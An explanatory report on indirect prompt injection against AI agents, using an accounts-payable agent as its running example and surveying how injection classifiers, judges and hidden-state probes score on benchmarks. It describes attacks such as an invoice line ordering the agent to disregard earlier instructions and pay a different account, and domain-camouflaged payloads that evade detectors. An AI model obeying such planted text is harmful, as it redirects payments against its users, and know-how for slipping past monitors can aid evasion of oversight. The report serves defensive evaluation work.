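# Attacks that general prompt-injection detectors miss in AI agents, and how to cover them

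## How injection detectors work inside an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment system, and reading what they return. Outsiders write much of that material, and an email, web page or product review can contain text meant to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The easiest defence to install is a detector, a separate component that scores incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Detectors stop many crude attacks but miss whole kinds of injection. Which kinds they miss depends on their training examples and on the information they have when they score the text.

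### The agent loop

For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. A clerk in accounts payable asks the agent to process the week's invoices. The agent has tools to search a shared mailbox, open attachments, look up a supplier's record (legal name, agreed bank account, payment terms) and schedule payments. The company has given it written rules, such as that every invoice must match a purchase order.

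The agent works in a loop. The model receives the rules, the clerk's request and a description of the tools, all as text. It replies with a tool call, here a mailbox search. The software around the model runs the search and appends the result, called the tool output, to the text so far. The model then uses all of that text to produce its next action. Over successive rounds, it might open an attached invoice, fetch the supplier's record and schedule a payment. The loop ends when the model writes an answer to the clerk instead of another tool call. The company controls the rules and the supplier records, but suppliers and anyone else who can send mail to that mailbox control the wording of the emails and invoices.

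All of this reaches the model as a single sequence. Tags mark which text came from the company, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these roles different authority, but nothing enforces the difference. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

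*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of how well models separate instructions from data, and none of the models tested achieved high separation. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either did little to improve the score or made the models less useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its tag contradicts that. A sentence in an invoice can therefore steer the agent even when the text around it is tagged as tool output.

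*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants the text in third-party data that the model will retrieve. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. The accounts-payable agent takes requests only from the company's own clerks, so it is mostly exposed to indirect injection.

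### Where a detector sits and what follows a flag

The detector usually screens every tool output before it enters the model's context. If the detector flags an output, the deployment either drops it and lets the agent continue, or stops the task and asks a person. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a study of fifteen released detectors, Liu (2026) counts the task as blocked in both cases, because a false alarm makes the task fail either way. In one of Liu's examples, an agent changes a password and receives the confirmation "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gives this message a score of 1.00, the top of its scale, so an agent that drops flagged outputs fails the task even though nothing malicious happened.

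If the accounts-payable agent silently drops a harmless invoice, a supplier goes unpaid, and perhaps nobody notices until the supplier complains. Stopping to ask the clerk makes the error visible but adds to the clerk's queue, and a clerk who sees too many false alarms will start approving them unread.

Some deployments check a detector's flags before acting on them. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe layered systems in which a fast filter reads everything and sends only what it flags to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the conversation. A false alarm from the filter then adds about a second of checking instead of causing the task to fail. The second check can't catch injections that the filter misses, because the filter doesn't pass them on.

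A guard can also sit between the model's decision and the tool that would carry it out, as in *StepGuard* (2026). LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit from Meta, covers both positions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) gives the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a poisoned review site. A text classifier should drop the page from the context. If it fails to, a second component that watches the agent's behaviour halts execution once the agent turns from planning a trip to summarising the user's chat history.

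### What each kind of detector reads

The most common kind of detector is a small classifier, which developers make by fine-tuning a compact language model on labelled examples of harmless and malicious text so that it outputs a score. Meta's PromptGuard 2 comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. Chennabasappa and colleagues timed them at about 92 and 19 milliseconds for 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, which is fast enough for a company to screen everything.

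These detectors are fast, but they work from limited input. Most of the detectors in Liu's study take only bare text, between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and only one accepts markers for the text's role and source. Some detectors split longer inputs into windows and keep the highest score, while others cut the text off at the limit and ignore the rest. Such a classifier is the standard example of a generic detector, which scores text for injection without using the agent's task, rules or earlier steps.

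The second kind, often called a judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted with a written question. Liu gave two such models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" at the first word of the reply. The operator's prompt determines what a judge can take into account. A judge given only the text is another generic detector, and adding the user's request makes it task-aware. Liu's judges had the request but no access to earlier steps.

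LlamaFirewall's second component, AlignmentCheck, is a judge that compares the user's stated objective with the agent's reasoning and actions over the whole run. Chennabasappa and colleagues call it experimental, and it is slower and more disruptive than their classifier, PromptGuard 2. In a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, while PromptGuard 2 reduced it to 47.0%.

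The third kind of detector uses the internal computations of the agent's own model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score. Its weights are fitted to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from moments when it has not. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Other methods use attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one token to another. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add its own.

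A hidden state reflects everything the agent has read so far, including the clerk's request, so in principle a probe has more information to use than any text classifier. But a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. Kale and Vishwanath rebuilt the probes from Dong, Liu and colleagues' *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) on six open models, then tested them on "clean twins", the same moment of the same task with no injection in it. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless twins, partly because they were responding to how far the conversation had progressed. Adding clean twins and harmless text in the same formatting to the training data, along with using a different fitting method, reduced that figure to 17% in applications that appeared in the training data.

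The table sets out what each kind of detector has to work with when the accounts-payable agent opens an invoice.

| Detector | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | The invoice text, or the first part of it | The clerk's request, the company's rules, the supplier's record, earlier emails, the payment that follows |
| Judge of one tool output | The invoice text and the clerk's request | The supplier's record, earlier emails, the payment that follows; the rules, unless the operator adds them |
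| Judge of the whole run | The request and the agent's reasoning and actions so far | Facts that appear nowhere in the run, such as a phone call confirming new bank details |
| Probe | The model's hidden state after it has read the invoice | Records the agent has not yet looked up, and the action it is about to take |

### Thresholds and error rates

Each of these detectors gives its input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

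Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that ranking inputs well is separate from making good allow-or-block decisions. In Meta's own tests on a private English set of jailbreak prompts, the first PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger PromptGuard 2 had 0.98. But their detection at 1% FPR, the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, was 21.2% for the first and 97.5% for the second.

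Detectors need a low FPR because most tool outputs are harmless. Kale and Vishwanath assume that one tool output in a hundred carries an injection, a rate they note is higher than estimates for web pages. At that rate, 10,000 out of a million outputs contain attacks. A detector with 80% detection at 1% FPR would flag 8,000 of those along with 9,900 harmless outputs, so more than half of its alarms would be false. At 10% FPR, it would raise 99,000 false alarms.

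False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An accounts-payable run that reads 20 harmless outputs at a 1% false-positive rate has an 18% chance of being interrupted. The same arithmetic applies when a detector scores a long document in windows. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document scored in 402 windows, where a 1% false-positive rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window.

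Someone has to set the detector's threshold in advance, using a sample of harmless inputs. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on single-purpose agents, used 100 benign queries and allowed at most 1% of them, or one query, to trigger a flag. One flag in 100 queries is compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 5%. Kale and Vishwanath tried setting the threshold on an application's own normal tool outputs, which requires no examples of attacks. A company could do the same with a few months of ordinary invoices.

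These rates don't show whether an attack would have worked. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, the six models carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs with the template used for the main tests, so an injection that a detector misses often fails anyway.

Four public benchmarks recur in work on injection detectors:

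- AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and checks by code whether the attacker's goal came about. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is close to the accounts-payable case.
- BIPIA inserts attack strings into emails, tables and code answers that a language model has to work with. It has no agent loop.
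- InjecAgent gives a model a single tool output that already contains an attack and looks at the response, without requiring the model to plan its way there.
- τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks of its own, and Liu added some by planting InjecAgent's instructions in product names.

### A crude override, and two causes of a miss

Suppose an invoice reaches the shared mailbox with an extra line under the total, instructing any AI system reading it to disregard its earlier instructions and send the full amount to a different account. The attachment tool returns the text and the classifier scores it. PromptGuard 2 targets this type of attack, which Chennabasappa and colleagues describe as explicit, repetitive and rich in patterns. The score is high, so the invoice never enters the agent's context and the clerk gets a notice. The wording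 alone was enough to block the invoice, whoever the supplier was and whatever the clerk had asked for.

A fixed list of forbidden phrases would also have caught this invoice, but David C warns against relying on one because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier generalises further than a list, though how much further depends on its training. Two altered versions of the invoice show where it can fail.

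In the first case, the same order sits in a field of a structured electronic invoice, surrounded by codes and tags. A person reading the file would spot it at once, but the classifier may miss it if its developers trained it on chat prompts, with no examples of attacks in these surroundings. Liu found that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, and that training a detector on an attack's exact words as a short prompt did not help it find those words inside a tool output. This miss comes from a gap in training that better examples can close.

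The second version states, in ordinary commercial wording, that the supplier has a new bank account, and it gives no instruction. Honest suppliers send this notice whenever they change banks, and a fraudster can copy it word for word. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the supplier has confirmed elsewhere, and the invoice text contains neither fact. The detector misses the attack because it lacks this information, and more training on invoice text will not supply it.

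A detector that reads only the text gives an honest notice and a fraudulent one the same score if their text is the same, so it flags both or neither. If honest and fraudulent senders use the same range of wordings equally often, the detection rate on these notices equals the false positive rate at every threshold. A threshold that flags 1% of the honest notices then catches only 1% of the fraudulent ones. Real fraudsters may write a little differently from real suppliers, and a classifier can use that difference, but an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts the injection to the defence in use, can remove it by copying a genuine notice.

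Meta's first PromptGuard tried to detect any attempt to redirect an agent's goal, including attempts without explicit override phrases. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, this produced too many false positives when the classifier lacked information about the user's intent or the application's goals, and they narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection if it asks for something that departs from the user's own request. Under that definition, nobody can label a passage with certainty without seeing the request, which a text-only classifier never receives.

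A rough way to tell the two causes apart is to give a competent person exactly what the detector receives. If the person can point to the attack, the detector needs better training. If the person first needs to see the purchase order or the supplier's record, someone has to give the detector that material or check the payment another way. The two causes can also occur together. When Liu gave a small classifier the user's request through an input its documentation does not describe for that purpose, the classifier detected fewer AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false positive rate, possibly because its developers had never trained it on such input.

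## Why benchmark scores do not show what a detector will miss

A company choosing a detector can rarely inspect its training data, so it relies on published scores. In November 2025, Mozilla AI's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared nine open guardrails on email and table tasks from BIPIA. PIGuard ranked first, according to the WashU news item *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. Liu also tested PIGuard on BIPIA, as well as on tool outputs from AgentDojo. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

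### Replaying the benchmarks without a model

To count false alarms, a researcher needs tool outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo and τ-bench both list the tool calls that solve each user task. Liu ran those calls as a script, with no language model choosing them, in simulated environments that contained no attacks, and saved their outputs. This gave 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from τ-bench's 675 retail and airline tasks.

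To produce the injected outputs, Liu planted one of AgentDojo's built-in attacks everywhere the benchmark lets an outsider write, then reran the same calls. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from the clean run's output for the same call, and harmless if the two matched, since the planted text had not reached it.

Liu first tried to label the outputs by searching them for the attack's wording. But AgentDojo converts its outputs to YAML, a structured text format that re-wraps long passages, so the search missed one of the main attack templates and labelled every output containing it as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would then have appeared to raise false alarms.

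The main AgentDojo set has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. On τ-bench, Liu put InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions into product names, which a marketplace seller could write, to get 584 injected outputs. The third test used 2,435 injected and 1,200 clean texts from BIPIA (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

Liu tested fifteen detectors, ranging from about 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu started from the most downloaded injection detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added detectors released in 2026 for use in agents. Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs that the test then scored. This favours the detectors, because a company has to fix its threshold in advance. On AgentDojo the threshold also depends on very few examples, since 1% of the 585 harmless outputs is about six.

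### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The table gives Liu's results for nine of the fifteen detectors. The false-positive rates are for clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold, and the detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
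| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PromptGuard (first version) | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

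At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Some harmless outputs, such as the password confirmation, score at or near the top of its scale, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless outputs through also misses nearly all of the injections. This problem is hard to see from PIGuard's AUROC on this set, which is 0.83.

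Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of detector pairs in the same order on both benchmarks, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Of the 105 pairs among the 15 detectors, 53 are in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 are in opposite orders, so the correlation is 0.01. Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA therefore barely helps predict which would do better on AgentDojo.

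The correlation is 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which agree on the order of 67 pairs of detectors and disagree on 38. None of the three correlations is statistically significant. With so few detectors, the two larger ones could reflect a moderate relationship or none.

Changing the attack wording within AgentDojo affected scores much less than changing benchmarks did. Liu ran a second AgentDojo set with five other attack templates, two of which were variants of a template in the first set. Scores rose from 82.2% to 87.9% for Horizon-Labs, from 72.2% to 79.4% for Prismor, and from 2.1% to 7.9% for PIGuard.

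False alarms were more predictable. Detector rankings by false-positive rate on clean tool outputs had a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench (p = 0.001). The rankings carried over better than the rates themselves, and Prismor's rate jumped from 6.5% to 46.2%. False alarms on ordinary prose are a poor guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs.

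Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar weakness in detectors they trained themselves. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out data from its own training sources. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.) But it also flagged 31% of harmless prompts from public chat collections that touched on security, system prompts or similar subjects. When they wrapped such prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or added an official-looking prefix, it flagged 81%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figures don't estimate the false-positive rate in normal use. They do show that a detector with a near-perfect F1 score can have a very high false-positive rate on some kinds of harmless text.

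### What the detectors had trained on

Only two of Liu's fifteen detectors have enough published training data to audit. PIGuard's contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with and without attacks inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. Liu's main results use only the test half, so PIGuard had not been trained on the attacks used to test it. But both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document, so the 95.1% measures how well PIGuard recognises new examples of a form of attack already in its training data.

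A more controlled comparison is possible because PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions. They appear there as short prompts, each paired with a generic task sentence, and never inside a tool's response. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, so the injected outputs had the same form and differed only in whether the attack was in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Nine unseen attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit from training on the same words, but the result is evidence against a large one.

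Horizon-Labs' detector, which scored highest on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its public sources and found no attack text from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates. Liu takes this as further evidence that the form of the training inputs matters more than shared attack wording.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but other results in the table complicate it. Sheltron's developers also report training it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught 95.2% of the injections on τ-bench and 20.1% on AgentDojo. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught more than half of the injections on both benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no agent data. Liu's account of Prismor suggests that one reason is how the attacks are phrased. AgentDojo's templates are explicit orders addressed to the model, much like the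 direct prompt injections in Prismor's training data, while InjecAgent's requests inside product names don't take that form. The label "agent-style" is therefore too broad to predict a detector's results, because the kind of document and the phrasing of the attack both matter.

Audits like these also find only exact copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports 27.1% overlap between its guard model's training data and a Russian injection test set, but only 0.07% for an English set translated from the same source items. Searching for matching text in one language misses the same attack in another. *Gate AI* (2026) adds that public injection datasets, including BIPIA, have almost certainly entered the pretraining data of the base models on which developers build detectors, and searching a detector's own training set would not reveal this.

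Some developers do state where their detector should not be used. According to its model card, *prompt guard oss small* is not intended to detect malicious instructions in retrieved documents, web pages, emails or tool output. These sources make up nearly everything the accounts-payable agent reads.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much familiar test data inflates a score. Fomin trained linear probes on the hidden states of four open models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, attempts to extract passwords, and indirect injections.

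Researchers usually test such a classifier with cross-validation. They shuffle all the examples together, set aside a fifth for testing, train on the rest and repeat until every example has been tested. The test examples are new to the classifier, but it has trained on others from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, researchers train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out and repeat this for each dataset. This is closer to how a detector would be used at a company whose invoices are not in any training set.

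The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets varied more. Accuracy on one public injection dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when its examples were left out of training, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When InjecAgent was left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none.

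This is partly because eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless examples, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset each one came from. For example, it can label any email from the Enron archive as harmless and any prompt in the style of a password-extraction game as an attack. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

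To see how much the attack classifier depended on such cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as many features, only a few of them active at once. Fomin retrained the classifier with each dataset removed in turn and checked how each feature's weight in the classifier changed. If removing any one dataset cut a feature's weight to less than half its original value or reversed its sign, Fomin counted the feature as a shortcut tied to particular datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) counted as shortcuts, compared with 44% on a larger Gemma model.

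The 28% depends on the cut-off. A stricter one would give 14% and a looser one 56%. The drop in AUC is better established than any explanation of it. Fomin does not claim that these features cause it, and removing all 14 changed the score by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

AUC also does not show how well a detector performs at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe with an AUC of 0.912 caught 20.5% of indirect injections, and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%.

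*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested five detectors that read the record of an agent's whole run instead of single outputs. Trained on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested on recorded AgentDojo runs, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself.

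They also found that that design could have learned to recognise five fixed attack strings, which appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only looks for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998, so a near-perfect score on AgentDojo can mean that a detector recognises AgentDojo's templates. The prompted judge AlignmentCheck, which had trained on neither collection, reached 0.930, so the failure is not inherent to the task.

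### Attacks that nearly every detector missed

A single detection rate also averages over attacks with very different aims. BIPIA sorts its text attacks into three groups. Task-irrelevant injections ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. Task-relevant injections change how it answers the user's question, for instance by having it reverse the text. Targeted injections pursue a specific malicious goal. Two more groups cover attacks through code.

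Liu scored each group separately, with every detector at its own 1% threshold. Task-irrelevant injections were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, found 93% of them, the first PromptGuard found 39%, and no other detector or judge found more than 20%. Coverage of the other groups was uneven. Sheltron found nearly 90% of both the task-relevant and the targeted injections, but only 16% of the attacks in one of the code groups. One of Liu's prompted judges did much better on code but caught only 1% of the task-relevant injections.

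Missing an invoice that gets the accounts-payable agent to do an extra job matters even when the job is harmless, because the agent is following instructions in a supplier's document without raising an alarm. The result also shows a limit of the agent benchmarks. Every attack goal in AgentDojo is an action, such as sending money, so a detector could get the top score on that benchmark and still miss almost all of the task-irrelevant group.

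Liu's detection rates are likely to be higher than a company would get. All the attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would lower every rate. The tools are simulated and return tidier text than real web pages and long documents. Liu chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and planting them in product reviews instead might have favoured different detectors. The study covers no commercial detectors, which are closed to outside testing of this kind. It is a single-author preprint, and Liu reports using the AI model Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, so others can check the numbers.

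### How many alarms are real

The earlier example, with one injected output in a hundred, already gave more false alarms than real ones, and rarer attacks make the ratio worse. If a share π of outputs carries an injection, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR).

If one output in 1,000 carries an injection, a million outputs contain 1,000 attacks. At Horizon-Labs' 82.2% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 822 of those attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs. About 8% of its 10,812 alarms are real.

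Catching every attack at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 45%. In Liu's main AgentDojo set, by contrast, 42% of the outputs carry attacks, so about 98% of the unmodified detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

Other evaluations have the same imbalance. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies of detectors that read agent runs. Attacked or anomalous runs made up between 16% and 86% of the examples in the test sets that also included normal runs, and no study varied that share. They then measured how the share affected their own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were attacked, its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. Precision also varied with the kind of harmless run, from 11.7% when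 all of them were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them came from the benchmark's set of hard cases.

Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs at its default threshold, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would do the same about one time in twenty, if the outputs count as independent samples. On τ-bench's larger sample, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7%. A company needs thousands of harmless outputs to tell a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and developers often leave this rate out of their published results. *Gate AI* surveyed published scores for competing detectors and found that F1 and detection rates were reported most often and false-positive rates least often.

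### From false alarms to blocked tasks

Users experience false alarms as failed tasks, so Liu also measured the share of AgentDojo's tasks that each detector would block by flagging at least one harmless output. The tasks average about 3.5 outputs each. Setting *N* = 3.5 in the earlier formula for independent false alarms, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives an estimate to compare with the measured share.

| Detector | FPR per output | Blocked tasks, if independent | Blocked tasks, measured |
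|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| PromptGuard (first version) | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The estimate is close for ProtectAI v2 and too high for the other two. Part of the error comes from using an average when tasks differ in length. A long task with several flagged outputs is blocked only once, so the formula overestimates somewhat even when errors are independent. But all three detectors ran on the same tasks, so task length can't explain the differences between them.

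Those differences come from how the false alarms cluster across tasks. ProtectAI v2 raised 102 false alarms across 67 tasks, while PIGuard raised 100 across 58. The first PromptGuard raised more false alarms than either but blocked fewer tasks. With only 97 tasks, these counts are uncertain, and Liu's 95% intervals for ProtectAI v2 (60–78%) and PIGuard (51–70%) overlap. Still, a detector's false-positive rate per output is not enough to predict how many tasks it will stop.

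When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer tasks, but those tasks fail repeatedly. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so retrying doesn't help. If the detector flags the confirmation from the accounts-payable agent's payment tool, every payment run will stop there until someone changes the threshold, the message or the detector.

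## Injections written in the language of the agent's field

The fraudster's notice of changed bank details in the earlier example is a domain-camouflaged injection, meaning one worded like the expert content of the document it appears in. Suppose the notice also asks the customer to pay open invoices into the new account.

Camouflage differs from simple rewording and from encoding. A clerk who read a reworded override would notice it, because it still gives an order that doesn't belong on an invoice. Encoding hides text from a detector by converting it into other characters, but software can often reverse the conversion and scan the result. A camouflaged notice is already in plain language, so there is nothing to decode.

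Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from camouflage. A supplier who writes that early payment would help its cash flow is trying to influence whoever handles the invoice, but it does so openly and in its own name. A fraudster falsely claims to speak for the supplier and wants a payment that the clerk never meant to make, but neither fact is apparent from the wording. Researchers also disagree about whether false content that contains no request counts as an injection.

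### Detection of overt and camouflaged attacks

Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, measured how much this kind of wording lowers the detection rate. The study has 45 tasks, 15 each in finance, law and general questions such as summarising a news article. Each task has an instruction, a clean document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong answer an attacker would want, such as a recommendation to sell a share.

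Pai attacked every task with two kinds of payload (the text an attacker plants). Static payloads come from a fixed set of 20 templates and are overt, for example overriding earlier instructions or assigning the model a new role. Camouflaged payloads are meant to produce the same wrong answer but are written in the style of the surrounding document. Pai used three camouflaged payloads per task, or 135 in total.

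The main detector was a language model whose prompt contained five labelled examples (few-shot prompting): three overt injections and two clean documents. For each document, the model gave a verdict, a confidence level (low, medium or high) and a one-sentence reason. Pai ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and repeated them on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Pai calls the resulting measure the camouflage detection gap:

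gap = detection rate on static payloads − detection rate on camouflaged payloads.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, static payloads | 93.8% | 100% |
| Detection, camouflaged payloads | 9.7% | 55.6% |
| Camouflage detection gap | 84 points | 44 points |
| Attack success, static payloads | 18.9% | 55.4% |
| Attack success, camouflaged payloads | 11.8% | 65.9% |

Pai also compared the two versions of each attack directly. The detector never caught the camouflaged version when it missed the static one. It caught only the static version on 40 tasks on Llama and 19 on Gemini, according to counts derived from the published test statistics.

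The gap appeared in all three fields. It was widest in law (93 points on Llama and 53 on Gemini) and narrowest in finance (74 and 29). Pai suggests that the formulaic structure of legal clauses makes inserted text especially hard to detect. The few camouflaged payloads that the Llama detector caught tended to sound slightly more like commands, which suggests that the detector was still responding to traces of the overt style.

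### Confident misses

Having a person review the verdicts that the detector was unsure about would have caught almost none of the missed injections in Pai's study. Gemini missed 60 camouflaged injections and labelled 58 of them clean with high confidence, so a reviewer who checked every less confident verdict would have found two. Pai reports that Llama had high confidence in 118 of its 122 misses. Its confidence was just as high in the few cases it caught.

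Pai's explanation is that the detector checks for surface signs of an injection, such as override phrases, commands and attempts to redefine the model's role. A camouflaged document has none of these signs, so the detector classifies it as clean with high confidence.

Pai's conclusion that adjusting a confidence threshold cannot fix the problem goes further than the evidence supports. It relies on the model's own choice between "low", "medium" and "high", which is a coarse measure. Liu's judges, described earlier, produced a continuous score from the probability of answering "Yes". Pai does not report a score like that, which might still rank camouflaged documents above ordinary ones even if the model would call both clean.

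Pai also tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that screens for 13 categories of harmful content, such as violence and hate speech. It flagged none of the camouflaged payloads and only 11.1% of the static ones. Advice to sell a share is not harmful content in this sense, even if an attacker planted it. A later paper, *PARSE* (Pai, 2026), therefore describes the result as a category mismatch, not the defeat of an injection detector. Pai ran this test on stand-in payloads because the logs did not include the originals.

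Llama Guard 3's gap is 11 points, far smaller than the main detector's on either model, because it catches few injections of either kind. A detector that never flags anything would have a gap of zero. A company comparing detectors therefore needs both detection rates as well as the gap.

### One added example per field

As a remedy, Pai tested adding three camouflaged examples to the detector's prompt, one for each field. Detection of camouflaged payloads rose from 54.8% to 90.4% on Gemini, but only from 11.1% to 19.4% on Llama. Detection of static payloads barely changed on either model.

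In Pai's interpretation, Gemini worked out the general pattern from a few examples and Llama could not. This is plausible, but two models from different companies are too few to show that capability made the difference.

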